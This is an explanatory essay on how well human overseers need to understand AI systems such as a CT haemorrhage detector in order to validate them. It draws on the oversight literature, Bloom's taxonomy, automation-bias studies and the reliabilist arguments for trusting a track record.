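# How deeply human overseers must understand an AI system to validate it

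## What it means to oversee and validate an AI system

Human oversight of an AI system means watching what the system does and stepping in when it goes wrong. Hospitals use AI systems to read scans, banks use them to score loan applicants, and courts use them to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. These systems all make mistakes, and a common safeguard is to make a person responsible for catching them. The European Union's AI Act requires this safeguard for systems it classes as high-risk. An *overseer* is a person whose assigned job is to monitor, approve, audit or stop an AI system.

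*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as a deliberate human activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight is deliberate, an organisation has to appoint the overseer, train them and give them time and authority. On this definition, oversight is effective if harms become rarer or less severe. The least demanding form of oversight is taking over when the system fails. A more demanding form is spotting wrong outputs and overriding them. The most demanding is relying on the system selectively enough that the person and the system together do better than either alone.

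Using an AI system is different from overseeing it. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a patient who uses a mental health chatbot while an overseer watches the conversation for signs of danger. One person can also do both, like a radiologist who reads a scan with an AI tool and corrects the tool's errors.

### A running example: a tool that flags brain haemorrhage

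Bleeding inside the skull is an emergency, and doctors usually look for it with a CT scan of the head. Gaube and colleagues examine the oversight of an AI tool that analyses these scans. The tool highlights suspect regions, gives a probability that the patient has a bleed, and can move a worrying scan up the reading list. The radiologist makes the final decision on what to report. The tool performs worse when the patient has moved, when dense bone has left streaks in the image (beam hardening), after surgery, and on scanners or patients unlike those in its training data. Harmless calcium deposits can also cause errors.

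Four people share the oversight, in a slight simplification of the roles that Gaube and colleagues describe.

| Person | What they decide | What they have to go on |
|---|---|---|
| Clinician (a radiologist or emergency doctor) | Whether to accept or override the tool's output for this patient | The scan, the tool's flag and score, the patient's history |
| Senior radiologist | Whether diagnoses reached with the tool hold up, and whether to restrict its use | Audit logs, past cases, disagreements between tool and readers |
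| Clinical safety officer | Whether performance has drifted, and whether to raise the alarm | Alert rates, error trends, incident reports |
| Developer | Whether to release, recalibrate or retrain the model | Test results, training data, code, reports from hospitals |

Such tools are already in ordinary use. Del Gaizo, Del Gaizo and Shahoumian (2026), in *Radiologist Perceptions of an AI Tool for Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection in Teleradiology*, surveyed 65 radiologists who had a commercial haemorrhage detector on their screens. Only 18.5% found the frequency of its false alarms acceptable, and many of their comments cited calcifications and image artefacts as causes. *Real-Life Performance of a Commercially Available AI Tool for Post-Traumatic Intracranial Hemorrhage* similarly attributes 16 of 46 false alarms to calcification, 9 to beam hardening and 7 to tumours. The tool in that study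 also missed 11 haemorrhages, mostly minor ones. Yet in three cases the tool was right and the final radiology report was wrong, so an overseer who overruled the tool at every disagreement would have left those three mistakes in place.

### Validating an output, a deployed system and a new model

NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of the US standards agency's framework for managing AI risk, takes its definition of validation from the international quality standard ISO 9000. Validating something means confirming, with objective evidence, that it meets the requirements for a specific intended use. For a human overseer, this means reaching a justified judgement that a system, or one of its outputs, is fit for a stated use. The use must be stated because a tool that detects haemorrhages might be good enough to reorder the list of scans waiting for a doctor, but far from good enough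 to clear scans that no doctor will look at.

The clinician validates a single output about whether a scan shows blood. The evidence is mostly in the image, and the judgement applies to one patient.

Validating a deployed system means checking whether the tool still detects enough haemorrhages without too many false alarms in this hospital and on these scanners. A single scan cannot show this, so the safety officer needs many cases and a reliable record of which patients had a haemorrhage.

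Before release there is no record of ordinary use, so the developer or buyer has to infer from test results how the system will perform on future patients. That inference is only as good as the resemblance between the test cases and those patients. Banks have long experience validating models before use. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, covers statistical models and simpler forms of AI but excludes generative and agentic systems. Validation generally comes before a model's first use and examines both the model's design and how its outputs compare with real outcomes. If a model is urgently needed sooner, sound practice is to limit its use or monitor it more closely. Monitoring continues after validation because customers and markets change. The regulators also ask for "effective challenge", meaning critical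 analysis by experts who are independent enough to object and influential enough to get changes made.

A judgement about an AI system's outputs can differ widely from a judgement about the system itself. *Standalone AI Versus AI-Assisted Radiologists in Emergency ICH Detection* cites studies in which haemorrhage detectors caught 92% to 98.1% of bleeds and correctly passed 89.7% to 96% of clear scans. If 50 of 1,000 scans showed a bleed, a tool near the bottom of both ranges, at 92% and 90%, would flag 46 of the 50. It would also flag 95 of the 950 clear scans, so about two in three flags would be false. A clinician who remembers the flags will think the tool is poor, while a safety officer who looks at the share of bleeds caught will think it is good. Both are right about the facts, and whether the tool is fit depends on what the hospital wants it for.

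Hundreds of US hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns that a patient may be developing sepsis, before anyone had evaluated it independently. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews a later outside evaluation across 38,455 hospitalisations, which found that the model missed two thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians had worked with the model daily without anyone recognising how badly it performed. Sánchez attributes this to clinicians seeing alerts one patient at a time, which doesn't show them how the model performs across a population. Missed cases are even harder to notice because they produce no alert.

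### Four objects of understanding

"Understanding the AI" is ambiguous, which causes much of the confusion about what overseers should know. *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) defines three functions that a person can understand. For any input X, f(X) is the correct answer, g(X) is the model's answer, and z(X) is the model's error, which equals 1 where f(X) and g(X) differ and 0 where they agree. A person has their own approximation of each function, and the closer it is to the real one, the better they understand it. Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that measured human understanding in experiments and found no quantitative measure that fell outside these three functions.

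A person can have some of these three kinds of knowledge without the others. Suppose the tool can only answer "bleed" or "no bleed" and its answer is already on the screen. Then knowing whether the tool is wrong is the same as knowing the truth about the patient, so a radiologist who can read the scan can catch the error while knowing nothing about how the tool behaves. An engineer, on the other hand, might predict perfectly that the tool will flag a certain bright spot without knowing whether the spot is blood. Chen and colleagues argue formally that explanations drawn from a model can improve a person's grasp of g (the model's behavior), but cannot improve their grasp of f (the truth) or z (the model's errors) unless the person brings relevant knowledge of the task. For example, a heat map over the bright spot does little to help someone who cannot tell blood from calcium judge whether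 the tool is right.

For oversight it is worth distinguishing four objects of understanding:

- The *task domain* is the subject matter itself, such as what a haemorrhage looks like and what else resembles one. It corresponds to f.
- The *system's behaviour* is what the tool outputs for which inputs, and where it tends to fail. It covers both g and z.
- The *evidence about the system* consists of the tests, studies, logs and documents that support a claim about it, together with their weaknesses.
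- The *internal mechanism* is what happens inside the model between the scan and the score.

Chen and colleagues do not separate the last two. They count knowledge of the mechanism as part of understanding g, and a body of evidence is not a function of the input. But overseers often have access to one without the other. For example, a bank that buys a model may never receive its code, training data or method, but the Federal Reserve still expects the bank to validate the model by learning what it can about the design and monitoring how the model performs.

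Someone can be an expert in one subject relevant to oversight and know almost nothing about another. An experienced neuroradiologist may not know that the tool confuses calcification with blood. The developer who knows every layer of the network may be unable to read a head CT. The safety officer may be good at spotting changes in the alert rate but unable to explain them.

Evidence is perhaps the easiest object to neglect, because a good accuracy figure seems conclusive. Sánchez recounts an audit by Obermeyer and colleagues of a US algorithm that selected patients for extra care. Its designers had used past health spending as a stand-in for illness. The algorithm predicted spending accurately, but less money is spent on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, so it passed over many Black patients who needed help. Checking its predictions against the spending data would not have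 revealed the fault, because finding it required asking whether spending was the right thing to measure.

### What an effective overseer needs

Knowledge is only part of the job. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, hold that an overseer is effective if and only if four conditions are met:

1. *Causal power*: the overseer can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that does not work gives no causal power, and neither does a right to object that everyone ignores.
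2. *Epistemic access*: the overseer has sufficient knowledge of the situation, including what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
3. *Self-control*: the overseer can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that nobody could keep their mind on it.
4. *Fitting intentions*: the overseer wants to reduce the risks. An admissions officer who overrides a system in order to keep out applicants of a certain race has plenty of power and knowledge, and is still a failure as an overseer.

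On this account, anyone who meets the first three conditions is morally responsible for how the oversight turns out. A clinician who signs off outputs without the knowledge to judge them is therefore not morally responsible, even if the form says otherwise. Gaube and colleagues warn that such people can become scapegoats for the failures of designers or employers.

How deeply an overseer must understand an AI system is a question about the second condition, epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues acknowledge that they do not settle it. Overseers can be unsure or even ignorant about some things if they know enough to achieve their objectives, and how much is enough depends on the context. The definition is intentionally vague because it has to cover both factory robots and university admissions. But a hospital needs a more specific standard to train and test overseers, so it has to specify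 whether they should be able to state facts about the tool, explain them, apply them to a new case, or judge the tool as a whole.

### Mental models and automation bias

A *mental model* is a person's internal picture of how a system works, which they use to predict and explain what it does. Mental models are partial, change with experience and are sometimes wrong. *From Use to Oversight* (Rismani, Blodgett and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a functional mental model, which covers how to use a system, from a structural one, which also covers how the system works. The most useful description for overseers may be the one in *Measuring User's Mental Models of Speech Translation in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which equates a mental model with a person's grasp of a system's strengths, its weaknesses and the boundaries of its errors.

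Understanding how an AI system works helps people oversee it in some settings, but may not in others. Rismani and colleagues cite research on adaptive cruise control, in which drivers who understood the system's logic were better able to override unsafe behaviour than drivers who knew only the controls. In their own experiment, 48 people wrote a cover letter with an AI assistant that sometimes suggested ungrammatical text. Half had watched a video on how to use the assistant, and the other half had watched one that also explained how it worked. The second group understood the assistant better, but their letters contained more grammatical errors and they tended to accept more of the flawed suggestions. Rismani and colleagues had predicted the opposite, and a pilot with eight people had also pointed the opposite way. This is one small study of novices and grammar mistakes, which is too little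 evidence to conclude that explaining a system does harm. It does suggest that people can understand how a system works without staying alert to its errors, and that understanding it can make them overconfident and less alert.

*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking for oneself. Sánchez describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust; 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. An AI system's failure to flag a problem can also mislead people. In a study of ten British breast-screening readers, median sensitivity on cancers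 that the AI had missed was 71% without the AI's help and 39% with it.

Both experiments contained far more machine errors than a clinic would see, so they are better evidence that the bias exists than of its size in practice. Their results also seem to conflict with what radiologists report about themselves. In the survey by Del Gaizo and colleagues, only 3.1% said they trusted the haemorrhage tool when it conflicted with their first impression, and only 6.2% said they looked less carefully after a negative result. The tool's many false alarms may keep its users wary, or people may be poor judges of their own vigilance, in which case asking overseers whether they are paying attention will not reveal much. Reliable systems may well be harder to oversee because, as Sterz and colleagues note, it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when a system nearly always works.

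An overseer's approval is evidence that an AI system or its output is fit for use only if the overseer would have withheld approval had it been unfit. If a clinician would have signed a report whatever the tool had flagged, the signature is no further evidence that the flag is right. The same is true of a senior radiologist who would have passed any audit log, a safety officer who would have read any dashboard as normal, and a developer who would have released the model on any plausible test results.

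## Four levels of understanding and how to tell them apart

An examiner can't observe understanding directly, only what it enables a person to do. In *Conceptualizing understanding in explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)*, Speith, Crook and colleagues (2024) propose defining a person's understanding of an AI system by these abilities. (Explainable AI is the field that tries to make AI systems understandable to people.) They object to the unqualified phrase "sufficient understanding", from the proposal for the EU's AI Act, because what is sufficient depends on who needs to understand which part of the system, and why. A rejected job applicant may want the reason for one decision, while the developer of the hiring system may need to know whether the system is fair.

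A hospital can write an ability into a job description and then test for it. For overseers, four levels are usually enough:

- *Recall level*: the person can state facts about the system, such as its intended use and its listed failures.
- *Comprehension level*: the person can explain in their own words what an output or a limitation means.
- *Application level*: the person can use what they know on a new case, by predicting what the system will do, overriding it or escalating a problem.
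- *Evaluation level*: the person can judge whether the system, or the case made for it, is good enough, and can find what is wrong with it.

A level of understanding means little without a stated subject. A radiologist may be at the evaluation level on head CTs, at the recall level on the behaviour of the haemorrhage tool, and know nothing about the tool's internal mechanism. A usable requirement therefore specifies both the level and the subject, for example "application level on the system's behaviour".

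### Bloom's taxonomy and its revision

The four levels come from educational assessment. In the late 1940s Benjamin Bloom, of the University of Chicago's examinations board, wanted universities to share test questions to reduce the work of preparing annual exams. Sharing only works if teachers agree on what each question tests, so Bloom and a group of measurement specialists spent several years developing a classification, which they published in 1956 as the *Taxonomy of Educational Objectives*. Krathwohl, who co-authored both the original and its 2001 revision, recounts this history in *A Revision of Bloom's Taxonomy*.

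The 1956 taxonomy has six categories, ordered from simple to complex: knowledge, comprehension, application, analysis, synthesis and evaluation. Bloom's group assumed that a student has to master each one before the next. When people later used the taxonomy to classify real courses and tests, they almost always found a heavy emphasis on recognising or recalling information. A course for overseers could easily have the same emphasis, because a question about the tool's intended use takes a minute to write, while a fair question about a new case needs a scan, an output from the tool and an expert to decide the right answer.

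The revision turned the categories into verbs (remember, understand, apply, analyse, evaluate, create) and put creating above evaluating. It also split the categories into 19 narrower processes. Understanding, for instance, includes summarising, comparing and explaining. Evaluating means making judgements based on criteria and standards, and consists of checking and critiquing.

The other main change was a second dimension for the kind of knowledge involved, which can be factual, conceptual, procedural or metacognitive. "Remember the tool's listed failures" combines remembering with factual knowledge. "Explain why most flags can be false even though the tool catches most bleeds" combines understanding with conceptual knowledge. Metacognitive knowledge is knowledge about thinking, including one's own. For overseers, it would include knowing that they tend to check less carefully after a long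 run of correct flags.

Two of the six verbs, analysing and creating, do not have their own level among the four for overseers. Analysing is part of the evaluation level, because finding the fault in a validation study means examining its parts. Creating is left out because someone can oversee a haemorrhage detector without being able to build one.

### Miller's pyramid and situation awareness

Medical schools often use a different scheme, which the American medical educator George Miller proposed in 1990. It distinguishes whether a doctor knows, knows how, shows how and does. A doctor who *knows* has the facts, and one who *knows how* can describe what to do with them. One who *shows how* performs in front of an examiner, perhaps with an actor playing the patient, and one who *does* performs in ordinary work, when no examiner is there.

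Bloom's categories sort questions by the thinking they require, while Miller's pyramid sorts tests by how close they come to real work. The two can vary independently. A radiologist who writes that they would override a false flag reaches Miller's "knows how" level, and one who overrides it in a simulated reading session reaches "shows how." Only records from real shifts reveal what the radiologist "does," the last level. That level is important because of automation bias, which may lead someone who catches every false flag in an examination to accept them late in a night shift.

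In human factors research, which studies how people work with machines, Mica Endsley defined *situation awareness* in 1995 as perceiving what is in one's surroundings, comprehending what it means and projecting what will happen next. *The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) turns these steps into three kinds of information that people need about an AI system: what it did, why it did it, and what it will do next or would do in other circumstances. Projection can mean predicting the output that would follow from a changed input, or working out which input would produce a desired output.

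General knowledge of a tool does not guarantee situation awareness. A radiologist may know that the haemorrhage tool does badly when patients move, and still not notice that this patient moved. Endsley devised a test of situation awareness called SAGAT, in which the examiner freezes a simulation at random moments and asks the participant about the current situation. The questions are based on an analysis of what the participant needs to know to do their job. Sanneman and Shah recommend a similar test for AI explanations.

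For the CT tool, an examiner could freeze a simulated reading session, hide the screen, and ask which waiting patients the tool has flagged, what might have caused the latest flag, and whether the tool is likely to flag the scan now loading. A radiologist who does badly on this exercise but well on a written test may need a clearer screen or fewer interruptions, and more teaching would probably not help much.

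### Six clusters of abilities

Speith and colleagues surveyed accounts of understanding in philosophy, psychology, education, AI and human factors research, and grouped the abilities they found into six clusters. Their running example is a system that ranks job applicants, including one called April, for a hiring manager.

1. *Recognising* is grasping what a piece of information refers to. The hiring manager recognises that April is ranked tenth, which is all that anyone needs in order to follow the system's recommendation. Even this can be difficult if the information comes as an unlabelled heat map or a correlation matrix.
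2. *Assessing* is judging accurately when an output, or something else about the system, is inadequate or unreasonable, or has an unacceptable risk of being so. After a rejection, April would want to assess whether the system treated her unfairly.
3. *Predicting* is anticipating what the system will do with a given input. A recruitment consultant with enough experience of the system may predict that it will rank April highly. The consultant can learn to do this by watching inputs and outputs, without knowing what happens in between.
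4. *Intervening* is acting on the system to achieve a goal. April might add details to her application that she knows to be influential, and a developer might change the model to make it fairer. Both have to reason backwards from the result they want.
5. *Explaining* is giving the causes of an output, or describing how the system's parts work together. A partial explanation might mention that education counts heavily. If the system is a decision tree, a complete one would describe the tree's nodes, how they are organised and how they interact.
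6. *Designing* is specifying which components a system needs and how they should fit together to meet its requirements. Training a deep neural network does not qualify, because the person who trains it does not specify how it works.

The clusters form a pyramid with recognising at the bottom and designing at the top. Intervening and explaining share a level because one person may be able to change a system without being able to put their knowledge into words, while another may explain it well but lack the technical skill to change it. Speith and colleagues allow for exceptions to this order. They also argue that people should aim for the ability their purpose requires, not necessarily the highest one.

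One objection to defining understanding by abilities is that people can perform well without understanding, by repeating an explanation they have heard or guessing correctly when a system has only a few possible outputs. Speith and colleagues reply that this is not really explaining or predicting, and that a careful test can reveal the difference. An examiner can ask the person to reformulate the explanation or make predictions for a range of altered cases. Asking people how well they understand is no substitute for such a test, because they can feel that they understand without having the ability. Rozenblit and Keil, whose work the paper cites, found that people systematically overestimate how well they understand everyday objects.

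A person might also understand a system and be unable to show it, perhaps for lack of words. This is a serious problem for a philosophical definition of understanding but matters less for oversight, because an overseer who cannot explain a fault to the safety officer will have trouble getting it fixed.

The schemes correspond only roughly:

| Level | Revised Bloom | Endsley | Speith and colleagues |
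|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | Remember | Perception, loosely | Recognising |
| Comprehension | Understand | Comprehension | Explaining, in part |
| Application | Apply | Projection | Predicting, intervening |
| Evaluation | Analyse, evaluate | Part of comprehension | Assessing |

### Where evaluation belongs

Bloom's 1956 taxonomy put evaluation at the top of its six levels, and the revised version puts it second highest. Speith and colleagues acknowledge that their level of assessing resembles evaluation, but they place it second from the bottom, below predicting, because people can notice a bad output without being able to predict it. When an image classifier labelled a person as a gorilla, anyone could see the mistake. Assessing sometimes takes only ordinary background knowledge, while predicting takes experience with the particular system.

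Most of this conflict disappears once we separate judging a single output, such as a flag on a scan, from judging a whole system. Speith and colleagues illustrate the latter with Sam, an auditor who checks whether the hiring system is fair overall. Sam has to assess the statistical properties of its decisions and reliably predict that future decisions will meet the same standard. His judgment of the system therefore depends on predicting its behavior, which is closer to Bloom's order.

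The schemes place explaining at different levels for a similar reason. The revised taxonomy counts it as part of understanding, the second category from the bottom, and one of Krathwohl's examples is a pupil explaining what British taxes meant for different groups of American colonists. The pyramid for AI puts explaining near the top because explaining there means giving the causes of an output or describing how the system works. An overseer at the comprehension level needs to say what a score means for the patient, but doesn't need to trace how the network computed it.

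Assessing can also be hard, despite its low place in the pyramid. Telling blood from calcium takes years of training, none of it about AI. If a hospital required its overseers only to be "able to evaluate the tool", a radiologist good at spotting false flags could seem qualified to approve the tool for the whole hospital. Daily practice with single alerts did not prepare the Epic Sepsis Model's users to judge whether it should be used across a hospital.

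### Whether the levels form a ladder

If each level required the one below it, a hospital could test only the highest level it cared about and assume the lower levels were met. Trainers would also have to teach the facts first.

A reasonable argument for this is that well-practised facts come to mind with little effort, which leaves more working memory for difficult reasoning. Agarwal (2011) attributes this view to the psychologist Daniel Willingham in *Examining the Relationship Between Fact Learning and Higher Order Learning*. Other psychologists argue more simply that people need some knowledge before they can analyse it. According to Educational Psychology Interactive's *Bloom et al.'s Taxonomy of the Cognitive Domain*, 40 years of research have generally confirmed the order of the first four categories, from remembering to analysing.

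Other evidence counts against a strict hierarchy. *Creating an Empirically Derived Bloom's Wheel* cites a 1973 study in which knowledge, or a general ability, supported all six categories instead of serving only as the first step. It also cites studies in which a question's category did not necessarily match its difficulty. Krathwohl gives up the strict order, since explaining something (understanding) can be more complex than carrying out a procedure (applying). He maintains only that the middle of each category is probably more complex than the middle of the one before. *The end of Bloom's taxonomy* points out that Bloom and Krathwohl wrote that evaluation is "not necessarily the last step in thinking" and may come before new learning.

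Agarwal (2019), in *Retrieval practice & Bloom's taxonomy*, tested the ladder more directly. According to Nebel's *Retrieval Practice and Bloom's Taxonomy*, participants read passages on disputed questions, such as whether welfare does more harm than good. Some then studied the passage again, some took a quiz on its facts, and some took a quiz with higher-order questions, which required more than remembering. Two days later they answered rephrased questions of both kinds. Fact quizzes improved performance on fact questions but not on higher-order ones, which improved only after higher-order quizzes. In a third experiment, with a sixth-grade social studies class, mixing both kinds of quiz produced a larger gain on the higher-order questions.

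As Nebel notes, the quiz questions were very similar to the test questions, so the benefit might be smaller for unfamiliar problems. All the participants had also read the material before any quiz, so the experiments cannot show that people reason well without facts. They better support the narrower claim that drilling people on facts does not by itself teach them to use those facts.

A hospital should therefore test each level it requires. Some radiologists will list the tool's weaknesses correctly but miss a scan that the tool is likely to misread, and others will do the reverse. A harder question also doesn't necessarily test deeper understanding. Many excellent overseers would get "What share of clear scans did the tool pass in the manufacturer's second study?" wrong, but it tests only recall.

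### Levels of explanation

Researchers have also used such levels to design and grade AI systems' explanations. *Towards Human Cognition Level-based Experiment Design for Counterfactual Explanations (XAI)* (Suffian, Khan and Bogliolo, 2022) takes the first three levels of Bloom's taxonomy and lists questions that a user might ask at each. At the knowledge level, users ask what the terms mean and how the system makes a decision. At the comprehension level, they ask why it gave a particular output, and at the application level, they ask how the output would change if they altered the input. The answers are counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have led to a different result, such as a higher income that would have secured a loan.

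In this proposal, a novice and a domain expert each say whether an explanation satisfies them. If only the expert is satisfied, the explanation counts as specialised and the novice can get further teaching. If only the novice is satisfied, it counts as invalid, since the expert has probably seen an error. This last rule shows a weakness in the method, because if a novice can be satisfied with a wrong explanation, satisfaction is poor evidence of comprehension. Suffian and colleagues present only a design, without user data.

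Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating machine-generated explanations*, grade the explanation rather than the person. Their Explanation Scorecard grew out of work with developers in a research programme run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its seven levels are ranked by how much an explanation helps users work out for themselves how a system behaves. The right-hand column applies the levels to the haemorrhage tool.

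| Scorecard level | What the user gets | Possible example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Surface features | What the AI looked at | A heat map over the suspect region |
| 2. Successes | Cases it got right | Earlier scans with correct flags |
| 3. Failures | Cases it got wrong | Earlier scans with false flags or missed bleeds |
| 4. AI reasoning | How it decides | The rule that turns image features into a flag |
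| 5. Diagnosis of failures | Why it got cases wrong | A note that calcium, like fresh blood, looks bright on CT |
| 6. Exploration | A way to change the input and see what happens | A control that erases a bright spot and recalculates the score |
| 7. Interactive adaptation | A way to correct the system and learn from it | Feedback on false flags that improves later flags and explanations |

The highest level that a system reaches becomes its score, even if it skips some of the levels below. Hoffman and colleagues scored 34 systems from published reports. The first two raters initially agreed only about half the time, and the team needed three rounds of scoring and several changes to the definitions before all the raters agreed. Nine systems ended up at level 1 and twelve at level 6. None ended up at level 5, although one of the level 6 systems also diagnosed its failures. Two reached level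 7. (The paper's conclusion puts 11 at the top two levels, but its individual scores add up to 14.)

For overseers, the levels that deal with failure are probably the most useful. Hoffman and colleagues warn that heat maps and successful examples can encourage undeserved trust in a system, and that examples of failure help people reject wrong ideas about how it works. But a high score describes the explanations offered to users, who may not learn anything from them. A hospital that buys a tool with level 6 explanations still has to test what its radiologists learn from them. The paper leaves open whether better-scoring explanations lead to richer mental models. Only 11 of the 165 reports the team started with discussed experiments in which people used the system.

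### One question at each level

Suppose a hospital wants to know how well a radiologist understands the haemorrhage tool. The questions and answers below are invented, but based on the weaknesses and accuracy figures of real tools.

| Level | Question | Good answer | Bad answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | In which conditions does the tool perform worse? | When the patient has moved, when dense bone leaves streaks, after surgery, and on scanners or patients unlike those in its training data. | When the scan is of poor quality. |
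| Comprehension | The tool catches 92% of bleeds and passes 90% of clear scans. One scan in 20 shows a bleed. How likely is it that a flagged patient has one? | About one in three. The 92% describes patients who have a bleed, and most patients don't, so false flags outnumber true ones. | 92%, because that is how accurate the tool is. |
| Application | This scan shows a small bright spot that looks the same as on a scan from two years ago. Will the tool flag it, and what will you do if it does? | It may well, because it confuses calcium with blood. A spot that hasn't changed in two years is probably calcium. I would override the flag, read the rest of the scan as usual and record the disagreement. | If it does, I'll report a bleed, because the tool sees things that I can miss. |
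| Evaluation | In a study at one other hospital, which left out blurred scans, the tool caught 95% of bleeds. Can we stop reading the scans that it doesn't flag? | No. The study left out scans on which the tool does badly, and our scanners may differ. Even at 95%, one bleed in 20 would go unread. The study might justify using the tool to reorder the reading list, after a trial here. | Yes, 95% is as good as most doctors. |

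Anybody could learn the answer to the recall question the night before, so it cannot show whether the radiologist would think of the list while looking at a real scan, or recognise a streak on it. The bad answer is true but too vague to help a radiologist decide which scans need extra care.

A radiologist may also answer the comprehension question well from memory, because the example is common in medical statistics courses. Changing the numbers helps to detect this. If half of the scans showed a bleed, the same tool would be right about nine flags in ten, and a radiologist who had only learned that most flags are false would get this wrong. Neither version of the question tests whether the radiologist can tell a true flag from a false one.

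The application question has two parts because each tests understanding of a different thing. If the examiner showed the flag and asked only what to do about it, a good radiologist could answer from the scan without knowing anything about the tool. Asking for a prediction first tests knowledge of the tool's behaviour. But a yes-or-no guess will be right about half the time, so one scan proves very little and the examiner needs a series. The series needs to include scans that the tool handles correctly, because otherwise a radiologist who distrusts every flag would get full marks.

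The evaluation question reveals that the study may have a problem. In practice, the radiologist might receive a 40-page report that discloses the exclusion of blurred scans in a footnote, and nobody would ask whether anything was missing. The examiner also has to grade the reasons for answering "no", because someone who rejects all medical AI would give the same answer. Even excellent reasons cannot show whether the radiologist would repeat them to a hospital director who has already signed the contract.

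## When a result can be checked without understanding the system

If a hospital can show the haemorrhage tool is reliable by comparing its flags with what patients turned out to have, knowing how the network works may add very little. Most drivers can't explain how their brakes work, and rely on a mechanic who has tested them. The hospital should therefore ask whether its staff need to understand the tool at all before deciding how well they must understand it.

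### The case for trusting a track record

Doctors often use treatments that they cannot explain. They prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before anyone knew how it worked, and they still prescribe lithium to stabilise mood although its mechanism is uncertain. Plausible explanations have also misled them. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because they thought removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until clinical trials showed that it did not. Another popular theory was that large doses of vitamins protect against cancer, but researchers stopped one trial early because people at high risk of lung cancer who took beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A were developing cancer and dying more often than the control group.

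Where nobody understands the causes well, a careful test is better evidence than a good explanation. If a hospital buys the less accurate of two bleed detectors because its staff can follow the reasoning, it may miss bleeds that the other would have caught. Radiologists are opaque too, since the reasons they give for a reading may be rationalisations.

Krishnan (2020) argues in *Against Interpretability* that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, and that people usually want it as a means to something else, such as a justified decision or freedom from discrimination. They can often get these things in other ways. If a hospital worries that the tool misses more bleeds in women than in men, it can compare the miss rates. Even a full account of how a network produced an output may not justify the output. According to Pedeferri's (2021) summary, Krishnan compares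 such an account to a person explaining an answer by describing how their neurons are firing. Krishnan does not claim to have made a decisive case for abandoning the concept.

Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, offer a theory of why a good record can justify belief. In philosophy, *reliabilism* is the view that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gives true results, even if the believer cannot explain the process. Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for trust*, developed a version for computer simulations, called *computational reliabilism*, which Durán and Jongsma apply to medical AI. Their example is a system that calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in trusting a dose if the system that produced it gives trustworthy results most of the time, and does so for reasons other than luck. Four kinds of evidence can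 support this:

- *Verification and validation*: developers compare the system's results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis*: they check whether a result reflects something real or is an artefact of how they built the model.
- *Past use*: they look at where similar systems have succeeded and failed.
- *Expert knowledge*: specialists judge the system and its results.

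None of these requires anyone to follow the computation inside the network. Durán and Jongsma also doubt that attempts to reveal it help as much as people hope. If a second program draws a heat map to show why the tool flagged a scan, the radiologist has to trust that the map reflects what the tool did, and that program may be as opaque as the tool. Durán and Jongsma say in their abstract that computational reliabilism does not require transparency, but they later call transparency necessary, though not sufficient, for establishing reliability.

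A reliable prediction also does not settle what to do. Durán and Jongsma imagine an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, and others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both groups could accept the prediction and say they were putting safety first.

Critics of this position point out that a tool helps patients only through what clinicians do with its output, so a less accurate tool that clinicians understand might help more than an accurate one they misread. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* argues that even approximate explanations can make teams of clinicians and AI more accurate and help clinicians justify their decisions. That is possible, but in the cover-letter experiment by Rismani and colleagues, the people who understood the assistant better made more mistakes.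 A hospital can compare two such tools by having radiologists read the same scans with each and comparing their final reports. This would still test reliability, but of the radiologist and the tool together.

A model can predict accurately and still be unsafe to use for decisions, as a well-known case from pneumonia care shows. Models trained on hospital records to predict who would die of pneumonia rated patients with asthma as lower risk than other patients. The prediction was accurate because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved lives. But a hospital that used the score to decide whom to send home would have put those patients in danger. Some researchers conclude that such models must be interpretable. Others reply that the models were reliable for predicting deaths under existing care, but that nobody had validated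 them for deciding whom to send home.

On either view, somebody had to know where the data came from and how doctors care for patients with asthma. Computational reliabilism can therefore remove the need to understand how the system works internally, but it makes understanding the evidence about the system more important.

### Bounded and unbounded checks

How much a person has to know also depends on what kind of check is available. *Ascertaining Learning* (Osano, 2026), a paper about university mathematics, distinguishes bounded from unbounded checks. A *bounded check* confirms an answer with little effort, without redoing the work. Suppose an AI system claims that v = (1, 1) is an eigenvector of the matrix A with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2), meaning that multiplying v by A gives a multiple of v. A student can do the multiplication and get (3, 3), which is three times v, so the claim is true.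 The student needs to know what an eigenvector is, but not how to find one.

An *unbounded check* has no such shortcut. If an AI system describes a growing population with an exponential curve, no quick calculation will show whether a logistic curve, which levels off, would have been better. The person checking needs to know roughly as much as they would to build the model themselves, and may need to know more, because a plausible mistake can be harder to catch than to avoid. Osano cites research by Selden and Selden, who found that undergraduates could be poor judges of a proof's validity and might go by its format and symbols instead of its logic.

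Osano advises students to delegate to AI only what they can verify independently. The rule is sensible for hospitals too, although a hospital can divide the checking among several people.

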